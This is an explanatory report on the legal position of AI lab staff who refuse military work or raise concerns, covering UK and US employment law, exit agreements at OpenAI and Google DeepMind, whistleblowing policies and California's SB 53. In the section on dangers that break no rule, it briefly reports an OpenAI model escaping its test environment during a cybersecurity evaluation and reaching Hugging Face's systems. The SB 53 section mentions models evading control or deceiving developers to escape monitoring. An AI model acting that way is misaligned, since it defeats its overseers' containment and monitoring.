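A right to refuse would let an individual employee stay out of a project that the company has chosen to pursue, whereas an ethics oversight body would help decide what the whole company may do. The CWU calls it "the right of moral refusal". In an article about the union campaign, published on the left-wing website ZNetwork, a DeepMind employee said members wanted "the ability to step away from work which violates their personal morals". No draft of such a right is public. Without the right, staff who object to a lawful project have little legal protection.

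### The duty to follow instructions

A British employer can usually dismiss someone who refuses a lawful and reasonable instruction. According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, refusing, even in good faith, can be gross misconduct, which justifies dismissal without notice. In a recent example, *Mr G Snelling v. Bumi Armada UK Limited*, the Employment Tribunal ruled against Snelling, who said the company had dismissed him for raising safety concerns. The company said he had ignored an instruction to "mobilise" for work.

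The employee's reasons still matter, because a tribunal considers whether the employer acted reasonably. Thompsons describes a hospital trust that lost a case because it treated an employee as simply disobedient and ignored his reasonable grounds for believing it was unsafe to return to work. A moral objection to a customer would probably carry less weight than a safety concern, but an employer could also lose if it dismissed an engineer without listening to the objection or considering other work for them.

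Losing an unfair dismissal claim will soon cost employers more. From January 1, 2027, employees will need six months' service instead of two years to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, and the cap on compensation will end, according to the government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. Faegre Drinker's *Unfair Dismissal Reform under the UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) gives the current cap as a year's pay or £123,543, whichever is lower. A senior researcher who forfeits share grants can lose far more than the current cap.

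Employees have less protection in California. Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2856* (2025) requires them to follow the employer's directions unless doing so is impossible, unlawful or a new and unreasonable burden. Employment there is also normally "at will", so either side can end it at any time, with or without cause (ALFA International's *California 2024 LE Compendium* (2024)). The company doesn't have to show that its instruction was reasonable, as long as it doesn't dismiss the employee for a reason another law forbids.

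### Danger and belief in British law

Section 100 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects employees who face a danger that they reasonably believe is serious and imminent. If they can't be expected to avert it, they may leave work and stay away while it lasts. They may also take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons". Thompsons gives the example of a kitchen worker who relied on this section after refusing to mop behind the fryers because wires were coming out of the wall.

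The Act doesn't limit "other persons" to colleagues, so an engineer could argue that they include people a weapon might hit. The argument would probably fail because the danger has to be imminent, and an engineer training a model months before an unknown customer uses it can't point to any particular attack.

The Equality Act 2010 is more promising, because it forbids discrimination over philosophical belief as well as religion. Tribunals apply a test from Grainger v Nicholson, a case decided in 2009. The Employment Tribunal's *Judgment Summary* (2024) in a later case sets out its five conditions:

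- the person genuinely holds the belief
- it is a belief, and not an opinion based on the information available at present
- it concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour
- it is sufficiently cogent, serious, cohesive and important
- it is worthy of respect in a democratic society

The second condition could be a problem for AI researchers. In McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs (2007), a magistrate did not want to place children with same-sex couples. He argued that there was too little evidence that this was good for the children, and he lost partly because the Employment Appeal Tribunal regarded that as an opinion. Andreas Kirsch's complaint that current models are "not robust enough" for military use has the same weakness, since it would no longer apply to better models. Sofia Liguori's objection to involvement in war is easier to present as a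 belief. Staff may therefore weaken their legal position by using the technical arguments most likely to persuade their managers.

A political belief can still qualify. The University of Bristol dismissed David Miller, a sociology professor, in 2021 over comments about Zionism and Jewish student groups. An employment tribunal found that his anti-Zionist belief met the test and that the dismissal was discriminatory. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld both findings in August 2026 in *University of Bristol v Dr David Miller* (2026). It rejected the university's argument that the Act excludes political beliefs, according to a summary by Brick Court Chambers, where one of Miller's barristers works.

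But Miller's case was about speech, and the tribunal gave weight to the fact that universities should expect their academics to cause controversy. It also halved his compensation for unfair dismissal because of what he had said about students.

David Mackereth, a doctor, lost his case after refusing to do part of his job. He began training in May 2018 to assess people claiming disability benefits, and said his Christian beliefs prevented him from using transgender claimants' preferred pronouns. Assessors met transgender claimants only a handful of times a year. A manager considered two ways around the problem, including a job without face-to-face contact, but thought neither was feasible. Mackereth left after a month. In *Dr David Mackereth v The Department for Work and Pensions & Anor* (2022), the Employment Appeal Tribunal found several errors in how the first tribunal had assessed his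 beliefs, but dismissed his appeal because the pronoun policy was a proportionate way to ensure respectful treatment of people who might be vulnerable.

An engineer who objected to military work would have some advantages over Mackereth. No vulnerable person depends on the engineer for an interview, and a large company usually has other work to offer. But the refusal must also be "intimately linked" to the belief, as Hornsey, Meyer and Larter (2026) explain. They describe an appeal that an employer won partly because the tribunal had too readily treated an employee's conduct as an expression of his protected belief. A pacifist could easily show such a link when refusing to build a targeting system, but would find it much harder when refusing to improve a chatbot.

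A former DeepMind engineer's claim against Google may bring these questions before a tribunal. Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the claim, gives the engineer's side in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026). The engineer says Google discriminated against them for believing that no one should be complicit in war crimes. Foxglove dates the dismissal to October 2025, while Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* dates it to September. Both reports say it followed the distribution of flyers and posters, and neither mentions a refusal to work. A win would therefore help employees who criticise a contract more than those who want to avoid working on it.

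### Religion and illegality in American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act requires employers to accommodate religious practice. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law, counts moral beliefs without a god as religious if the employee holds them "with the strength of traditional religious views" (EEOC). The wording comes from two Supreme Court cases, United States v. Seeger (1965) and Welsh v. United States (1970), as the compliance publisher J. J. Keller notes. Both concerned men who refused to fight in the armed forces, so a committed pacifist at an AI lab might well qualify.

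Most critics of the Pentagon contract would have more trouble showing that their objection is religious. Department of Labor guidance (2011) does not count social, political and economic philosophies as religious beliefs. An engineer who would help one country's army but not another's would probably seem to have a political objection.

An employee who does qualify can ask for different tasks or a transfer, and the EEOC's *Section 12* lists both as types of accommodation. Since Groff v. DeJoy (2023), an employer that refuses must show that the change would substantially burden its business. Google would struggle to show this for one engineer, but it might be able to for several hundred.

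California also forbids employers from retaliating against employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate a statute or regulation (Labor Code section 1102.5(c), reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code*, 2024). The activity must actually be illegal. Patrick Nejadian won $300,000 from Los Angeles County, but an appeal court reversed the award because he hadn't shown that what he refused to do would have broken any law (National Law Review's *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles*). By contrast, an employee who reports a violation needs only reasonable cause to believe that there is one (CDF Labor Law, 2025).

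Refusing is therefore riskier than reporting, because a judge decides only afterwards whether the employee was right about the law. The risk is even greater on a classified project, where the engineer may not know what the customer is doing. The section does not protect someone who accepts that a contract is lawful but thinks it is immoral.

None of these exceptions clearly covers a moral objection to a lawful military contract, so staff want the right to refuse projects written into their employment contracts. However, union recognition would not oblige Google to bargain over this demand.

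### Conscience clauses in medicine

Doctors and nurses already have a right of this kind. Under section 4 of Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has a duty to take part in an abortion if they conscientiously object, whatever their employment contract requires. They must still help if the treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. Objectors have to prove that their objection is genuine, but in Scotland a statement on oath is enough. In the United States, the Church Amendments of the 1970s protect staff who refuse on the basis of "religious beliefs or moral convictions", and also cover some federally funded research.

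The British right covers little beyond the treatment itself. Two Glasgow midwives who coordinated a labour ward also wanted to be excused from delegating to, supervising and supporting colleagues who cared for abortion patients. In Greater Glasgow Health Board v Doogan (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protects only people who take a hands-on part in the treatment.

Medical conscience clauses are workable because everyone knows which procedure the objector wants to avoid and when it will happen. Most AI engineers are much further from a military strike than the Glasgow midwives were from an abortion, and few would know about the strike in advance.

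### Informal arrangements and the Google refusal of 2018

Many objectors rely on a sympathetic manager. Mackereth told his trainers that his former hospital had helped him avoid dealing with transgender patients, but that arrangement gave him no rights when he changed jobs. An informal promise at a lab could end when a manager leaves or the team reorganises.

Nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap" security feature in 2018, though they had no formal right to do so. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) reports that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to their objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another source said the engineers had reduced its scope. The feature was not technically very difficult, so Google could easily have found other people to build it, but the refusal encouraged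 much larger protests.

The nine knew the feature was for sensitive government work, so they could refuse that one task and carry on with the rest of their jobs. Their refusal at most delayed Google, which by 2026 had agreed to supply AI for air-gapped classified networks.

### What a clause would have to settle

A contractual right would have to answer questions that the engineers and Hölzle could settle in conversation. The terms below are one possible version.

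| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Grounds | An employee may decline work designed or adapted for weapons, surveillance or an armed force if it violates a serious moral belief |
| Sincerity | A signed statement is enough unless the company has evidence that it is false, and a panel with an outside member decides disputes |
| Notice | The employee objects before starting, or within ten working days of learning about a new use, and hands over unfinished work |
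| Reassignment | The company offers comparable work at the same grade and location |
| Pay and promotion | Managers may not count a refusal against anyone, and the company compares objectors' pay with their colleagues' each year |
| End uses | The company tells staff which kind of customer a project is for and its known purposes, and tells them when either changes |

The grounds for refusal would be the hardest part to agree on. One employee told Computer Weekly that even administrative work for the Israeli military was wrong, so a clause limited to weapons and surveillance would not satisfy everyone. But if the clause covered any work for an armed force, an engineer could also refuse to help it with search and rescue. The company would probably want a list of excluded uses, because managers could check a project against it. Many staff would prefer a general reference to conscience, since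 no list could cover every project they might object to.

Insincere objections should be a smaller problem. An employee might invent a moral objection to escape a dull project, but they would gain little if the company chose the replacement work. Investigating an employee's beliefs in detail would also be intrusive and slow.

Pay is harder to police because a manager who resents a refusal can give other reasons for a smaller bonus or a missed promotion. Comparing objectors' pay with their colleagues' would reveal a pattern only if enough people had used the right to refuse, and in a small group the comparison might also identify them.

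### An engineer who improves Gemini

Suppose an engineer in London improves Gemini's ability to interpret video to help ordinary users search their own recordings. Google later supplies the improved model to an armed force for any lawful use, which could include helping analysts search drone footage. The DeepMind employee who wrote for ZNetwork says a whistleblower in Google Cloud's customer support revealed that the Israeli military was already using Gemini in this way.

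Under the terms above, the engineer had no grounds to refuse, because nobody designed or adapted the feature for an armed force. Widening the grounds to anything that a military customer might use would let the engineer refuse, but it would also cover nearly all work on Gemini, including bug fixes and safety research. A unified team that includes DeepMind's staff builds Gemini, as Engadget notes, so the company can't separate the engineers whose work reaches the military from the rest.

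The notice period doesn't help much either, because by the time the engineer learns about the contract, the improvement is already part of the model. Google can't practically remove it, so the engineer can refuse only future work.

Google could offer objectors a transfer to a team that doesn't work on Gemini. Other DeepMind teams predict extreme weather, optimise energy grids and contribute to research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. These teams could take a few objectors, but probably not hundreds. A transfer might also not satisfy them. Liguori was already working on energy grids, but she told Steinhorn that she could no longer find the motivation to stay at the company.

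The other gap is information about end uses. Google could tell staff that it had signed a military contract, but it would not know whether the military was using the video feature to guide attacks if the feature ran on an air-gapped network.

A clause could still protect people who do identifiable work for a military customer, such as adapting the model, testing it on military data or providing technical support. An engineer could refuse to adjust safety filters for the Pentagon as clearly as the nine refused to build the air gap. Whenever the company opened its models to a new kind of customer, the clause could let other employees who objected ask for a transfer, or leave with their share grants intact and no non-compete restriction.

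That would make leaving easier, but only a limit on what the company sells could let most engineers stay without contributing to military use. The employee who wrote for ZNetwork accepts that engineers can build AI used in war without intending any military application, and concludes that protection "can only be reached through political means". A right to refuse therefore can't replace the organisers' other demands.

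### Objections from managers and colleagues

When an employee refuses to work on a project, someone else will usually do the work, as Google could have arranged in 2018. A refusal clause therefore shouldn't be expected to end a contract, but there is still a case for having one, because it protects the objector's conscience and leaves the decision about the project with management. Similarly, a nurse who declines to take part in an abortion knows that a colleague will do so.

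That answer is less convincing when the objectors are hard to replace. Michael Brown, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, complained that protesters at Google, though outnumbered by the veterans and veterans' relatives who worked there, had "started to dictate an agenda of activism" (Fortune, 2021). If only nine people can build a feature, they can veto it by all refusing. If hundreds of engineers stopped improving Gemini, it would resemble a research strike without a ballot. A company would probably insist on a limit in such cases, perhaps requiring objectors to stay on the project until it had found replacements.

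A clause could also push unwanted work onto junior staff. Senior researchers can often decline a project informally because the company wants to keep them. A new recruit, or someone whose visa depends on the job, may be afraid to use even a written right and could end up with the tasks that others refuse. But this already happens without a clause, and a formal right would help junior staff more than people who can already say no. Asking for volunteers before assigning anyone to military work would reduce the pressure, because nobody would have to object openly.

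Managers may also worry that projects will become impossible to plan. Notice and handover rules would deal with sudden withdrawals, and a company could add an emergency exception like the one in the Abortion Act. Limiting the number of causes would be harder. A right to refuse "on moral grounds" would also cover an engineer who declined to work on a project for an oil company or an abortion provider, and colleagues who support the DeepMind campaign might find some of these refusals offensive. A clause that covered only military and surveillance work would be easier to run, but employees with other serious objections could fairly ask why those were left out.

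## Company rules on speaking out

Staff who lose an argument inside a lab may want to take it public, but their contracts can make that risky. A confidentiality clause bars employees from revealing what they learned at work, such as test results or the wording of a customer's contract. A non-disparagement clause bars current or former employees from criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and relies only on public information.

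Together these terms leave employees little they can safely say. A researcher who calls a model unsafe needs evidence to be believed, but that evidence is usually confidential. Without it, the researcher can offer only an opinion, and the non-disparagement clause forbids voicing it.

Owning shares gives people another reason to keep quiet, because criticism that lowers the company's value also lowers the value of their shares. Former employees of a privately owned lab may need its permission to sell their shares, so they have reason to stay on good terms with it long after they leave.

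Employers can justify some of these rules. A lab could not function if any employee could publish its research plans, and Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (2025) accepts that executives are right to fear leaks of trade secrets disguised as whistleblowing. But a confidentiality term already protects trade secrets, so a non-disparagement clause only adds protection from criticism.

### Why an unenforceable clause still deters

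Employees rarely know whether a court would enforce a clause. To find out, they would have to speak, wait for the company to sue and pay for a defence. British law voids any term that would stop a protected disclosure, but an employee has to judge before speaking whether a particular criticism counts as one.

Suppose a former researcher owns shares worth $2 million and sees a 5% chance of losing them by speaking out. The expected loss is $100,000, plus legal fees. The researcher would bear this whole cost, even though the public might benefit greatly from the warning.

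Companies sometimes enforce such terms. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published *Careless People*, a book critical of the company. Facebook's owner, Meta, then used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it. According to Transformer, when she appeared on stage in London in November 2025, she theatrically sealed her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

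### OpenAI's exit papers

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that employees leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. According to her summary, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduces, even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

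New employees had little warning of the lifetime ban. Their contracts said only that departing employees who refused to sign a "general release" would lose their profit participation units, OpenAI's version of shares. A general release is usually a promise not to sue the company over anything that happened during the job, but OpenAI's also contained the ban. A contributor to *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, an online discussion, doubted that the ban was valid, because a contract requires both sides to understand what they are agreeing to.

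Even careful readers disagreed about what OpenAI's exit agreements prohibited. Former employees had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", and another provision banned interference with OpenAI's business. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* first interpreted that provision as covering anything that might harm the business. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it prohibited only the theft of business relationships, and the paper conceded that he might be right. A former employee without a lawyer would have had as much trouble working out what was safe to say.

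Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024, refused to sign. He expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth, but he remained free to criticise the company.

OpenAI changed its position within days of Piper's report. Sam Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On May 23 the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

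If Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the company had kept people quiet just by threatening to take it. Dropping the threat cost OpenAI no revenue, while keeping it after the disclosure would have put off recruits.

The agreements were in the news again in July 2024 after insiders asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, to investigate them. The insiders complained that OpenAI seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such reports. In October it became the first large AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

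### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven were former OpenAI employees, four still worked there, and two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, were a former and a current employee of Google DeepMind. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* incorrectly described all 13 as former OpenAI employees. Six signers, all from OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

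The signers argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the labs accountable. Ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, they wrote, because it concentrates on illegal conduct and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- The company will not use agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money that people have already earned.
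- Current and former staff will have a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- The company will support a culture of open criticism and let staff discuss risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

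The labs have moved furthest on the first principle. OpenAI dropped its exit terms before the letter appeared. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in July 2024 that the company would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. That October, Anthropic made a broader promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed.

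The second principle is only partly in place. OpenAI and Anthropic accept anonymous reports, but neither has announced the process the signers wanted, in which reports reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The third is harder to judge because it concerns a company's culture. Staff at OpenAI and Google have openly criticised their employers' Pentagon contracts, though many others would sign letters only if their names stayed secret.

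No lab has publicly accepted the fourth principle. A company can reasonably ask who decides that the other processes have failed, since an employee might think so just because management listened and disagreed. The signers anticipated part of this objection and accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. A lab that wants fewer leaks therefore has a reason to build a channel its employees trust.

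### DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind kept a lifetime ban on criticism for more than two years after OpenAI dropped its own. Many staff in London had to accept the clause to get their jobs, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

Andreas Kirsch says he first challenged the clause internally, in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026, and that nothing changed. He left the company early the next month over its military work. On October 21 the BBC published an interview with Sofia Liguori, who had just resigned for similar reasons and was speaking despite her contract. She said that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Kirsch posted the wording from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made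 no exception for protected disclosures.

Leaving this exception out of the contract matters even though the law provides one, because an employee who has read the contract but not the statute will conclude that reporting a danger is forbidden.

The interview prompted other British staff to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. In the staff discussion, some posted an emoji reading "1984", after George Orwell's novel about a surveillance state. Two employees spoke anonymously to The Washington Post, which also reviewed a contract. One argued that the public deserved to know about possible harms and often had no other way to find out. One also doubted that Google could enforce the ban, but said that if it couldn't, the ban's purpose was "to basically intimidate people", IBTimes UK reports.

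On October 30, Google promised not to enforce the clause against employees who leave. Four days later, a spokesperson said the company had recently changed the terms for new hires, removing the part of the clause that continues after employment.

| Group | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on the new terms | The contract can still forbid criticism | The contract no longer forbids criticism |
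| Staff on the old terms | The contract forbids criticism | The contract forbids criticism for life, but Google promises not to enforce this |

Neither step frees current employees to criticise Google in public. The promise is also less certain than a new contract, because an executive made it in an internal discussion and later managers might want to go back on it. A former employee could ask a court to enforce it, but only after criticising Google and taking the risk that the promise was meant to remove. According to NDTV, current staff told The Washington Post that they also wanted the clause removed from existing contracts.

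Google was considering this, according to Steinhorn, but had not announced any change by early December. Kirsch's internal report had led to no visible result after about a month, while publicity led to a promise in nine days.

Google said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", but did not argue the clause's merits. Its conduct gives that statement some support. Kirsch publicly criticised the Pentagon contract for months while he worked there, and Google is not known to have used the clause against him or anyone else. No one has reported that DeepMind's clause is tied to vested shares, the link that made OpenAI's terms so threatening. But Liguori described a workplace where "you feel you are being watched" (IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow*), and staff who feel that way will not assume that the company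 would leave the clause unenforced.

Liguori also told Steinhorn that, based on her research, no other frontier lab has such a restrictive clause. That is plausible now that OpenAI has backed down, but hard to confirm because labs don't publish their employment contracts.

### What a usable internal channel needs

Google also tells its critics that they have "dedicated channels" for concerns "ranging from business ethics to misconduct" (Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*). Most whistleblowers try such channels first. The SEC reported in 2021 that three quarters of the people it had rewarded for information had first raised the matter inside their organisations. This figure comes from *AI Companies*, an appeal by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who report problems at AI companies.

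Anonymity is hard to provide in a small research team, because the details of a report may reveal who wrote it. Even asking about the reporting channel can attract attention. One former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took the internal whistleblowing training. A respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures.

The person who receives a report should not answer to the managers it concerns. OpenAI's 2024 policy sent reports through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any dispute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, uses a stricter test. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) assesses whether the people running the reporting channel can investigate senior management, and hire outside experts, without anyone's approval.

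Serious concerns also need a route to the board, because only the board can overrule a chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 for not being candid with them, and a board that can't rely on its chief executive for information needs other sources. Investigations need deadlines, because a report about a dangerous model is of little use if the investigation ends after the release. With a deadline, Kirsch would also have known when he could stop waiting for a reply.

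Protection from retaliation is the hardest part to guarantee. Another AIWI respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal for using official channels. A rule against firing whistleblowers doesn't stop a company from giving them small bonuses or dull assignments. Individuals can also retaliate. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes a case at Alibaba in which a vice president resigned over an employee's public accusations and later sued her for defamation.

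A good reporting channel may also benefit the employer. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies. Companies with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines. This association could arise partly because well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

### How the labs' policies compare

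When AIWI began campaigning in July 2025 for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, only OpenAI had done so (AIWI 2025). Anthropic published its policy in December, and OpenAI issued a revised version of its own on January 12, 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published theirs when AIWI assessed OpenAI's new version.

| Company | Published policy | Concerns covered | Anonymous reports | Recipient or route to the board |
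|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, revised January 2026 | Possible breaches of law or company policy, and serious health or safety risks | Yes | Reports went through the legal team under the 2024 policy |
| Anthropic | Partly, since December 2025 | Suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Reports about the officer in charge of that policy can go to directors |
| Google DeepMind | No | "Business ethics to misconduct", according to Google | Not published | Not published |
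| Meta | No | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| xAI | No | Not published | Not published | Not published |

OpenAI's policy has the widest scope. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed AI safety among its subjects, but defined it as violations of laws, regulations or company policies. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also invites reports of anything that could create a serious health or safety risk to customers or society. This partly addresses the complaint in the "Right to Warn" letter, since a dangerous decision may not break any rule. OpenAI promises not to tolerate retaliation and to share reports only with people who have a legitimate need to know.

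AIWI had sent OpenAI a critical evaluation of the earlier policy, but the company said it was already revising the text. The new version runs to 13 pages. Employees may still hesitate to rely on its promises, because OpenAI can dismiss most of them at will and they could lose large future payouts if it did.

Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) points out that it covers suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, so an employee worried about something the scaling policy allows would need another route. Anthropic also has an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, but it describes only the noncompliance channel as anonymous. The route to directors in the table comes from the October 2024 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy.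 Before publishing the whistleblowing policy, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its rules also protected people who report outside the company (*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025)).

Outsiders can't tell whether the three unpublished policies are good or bad. An evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which AIWI cites, ranked Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three, but it assessed Google as a whole, not DeepMind. Meta and Alphabet did not reply when Transformer asked in 2025 whether they would publish their policies.

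Low scores may reflect a lack of disclosure. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), all but one of the entries for regular, specialised staff training were zero, but some of those companies may train their staff without saying so publicly.

A published policy also doesn't prove that a channel works. AIWI wants companies to release figures on how many reports they receive, how they resolve them, and how many whistleblowers later leave. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published some statistics on their cases. When Anthropic was preparing its policy in December 2025, OpenAI had not committed to releasing such figures. Without them, employees have little besides colleagues' stories to help them decide whether to trust a channel.

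### Outside help

An employee who distrusts the internal channel can get advice elsewhere. The group most focused on the labs is AIWI, which Karl Koch founded in Berlin under the name OAISIS. It campaigns for better policies and supports individuals, and it offers to find funding for a whistleblower's costs (AIWI (2025)).

One of its services, Third Opinion, lets insiders ask independent experts questions without giving their names or revealing confidential information. An engineer who is unsure whether a test result is alarming can describe the problem in general terms. The expert's answer may resolve some concerns before the employee takes the risk of reporting a false alarm to the company. The service works less well when the danger depends on details the engineer can't disclose.

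Other groups serve a wider range of workers. Protect, a British charity, runs a free legal advice line on whistleblowing for workers in any industry. Psst.org, a non-profit for people in technology and government, lets them store information in an encrypted "digital safe". Its lawyers can then look for others with the same concern, since a report from several people is harder to dismiss and exposes each of them less. The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig advised the signers of the "Right to Warn" letter without charge.

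Employees still have to be careful about whom they tell, and a lawyer is usually safer than a campaigner or a journalist because the law protects confidential conversations with lawyers. Advisers may also meet resistance. While AIWI was campaigning for published policies, an AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Koch declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

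## Whistleblower law for AI lab staff

Staff who don't trust a lab's own reporting channel may be able to rely on a whistleblower statute. California passed one specifically for staff at frontier AI developers in 2025, and the US Congress is considering another. In Britain and the European Union, staff depend mainly on laws that cover every industry.

### What a whistleblower statute defines

A whistleblower statute has to define:

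- the people it protects, who may be only employees or may include contractors, former staff and outside testers
- the information that counts, which is usually evidence that somebody has broken a law
- the permitted recipients, such as a manager, a regulator or, in some countries, the press
- how sure the person must be, which normally means a reasonable belief, so that an honest mistake does not cost them protection
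- the remedy, such as reinstatement, lost pay or a court order to stop the retaliation

To be protected, a report usually has to satisfy every part of the legal definition. A researcher with solid proof of a crime may still lose protection by giving it to a newspaper first.

### Dangers that break no rule

Most American states protect only people who report a breach of the law. That works reasonably well in banking, which has detailed rules, but few laws limit how dangerous an AI model may be. The "Right to Warn" letter made this complaint in 2024.

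*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a more recent example. An OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. Federal civil servants can report any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but the protections for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

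Some lab staff may have additional protection because their employers sell to the government. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cite a law that protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A parallel law applies to Pentagon contractors. It is unclear how far either law would help a researcher whose concerns are unrelated to the government's contract.

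### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the company violates its framework. Employees can therefore report a violation of the framework as a breach of the law.

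The whistleblower rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also protect employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

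- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition leaves out many serious harms. A chatbot that worsened the delusions of thousands of people in separate conversations would not meet it, because there would be no single incident. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have had to show reasonable cause to believe that such a model could cause mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The definition also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so an employee could not use it to report the dangers of a lawful Pentagon project.

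The law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, model theft that leads to injury or damage, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The law clearly covers safety evaluators and probably covers security engineers, but it does not cover most of the people who train models. The definition of a covered employee does not mention contractors or former employees.

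Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report. The list does not include journalists, state legislators, or California's Office of Emergency Services. That office accepts reports of safety incidents from the public, but an employee who wants to report a danger that breaks no law is safer going to the attorney general.

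A large developer must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. It must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses. The law sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and the company could limit the channel to safety staff. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, praised SB 53 for recognising that staff need a secure channel and reminders of their rights.

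An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must show that their report was a contributing factor. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider how the retaliation might discourage other employees from reporting. The order stays in force if the company appeals. The court can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. But the law's $1 million penalties apply to failures such as violating the framework or publishing false statements, not to retaliation.

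SB 53 exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't easily find out how many people have made one. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymised figures each year on the reports the office has reviewed.

### Other lab staff in California

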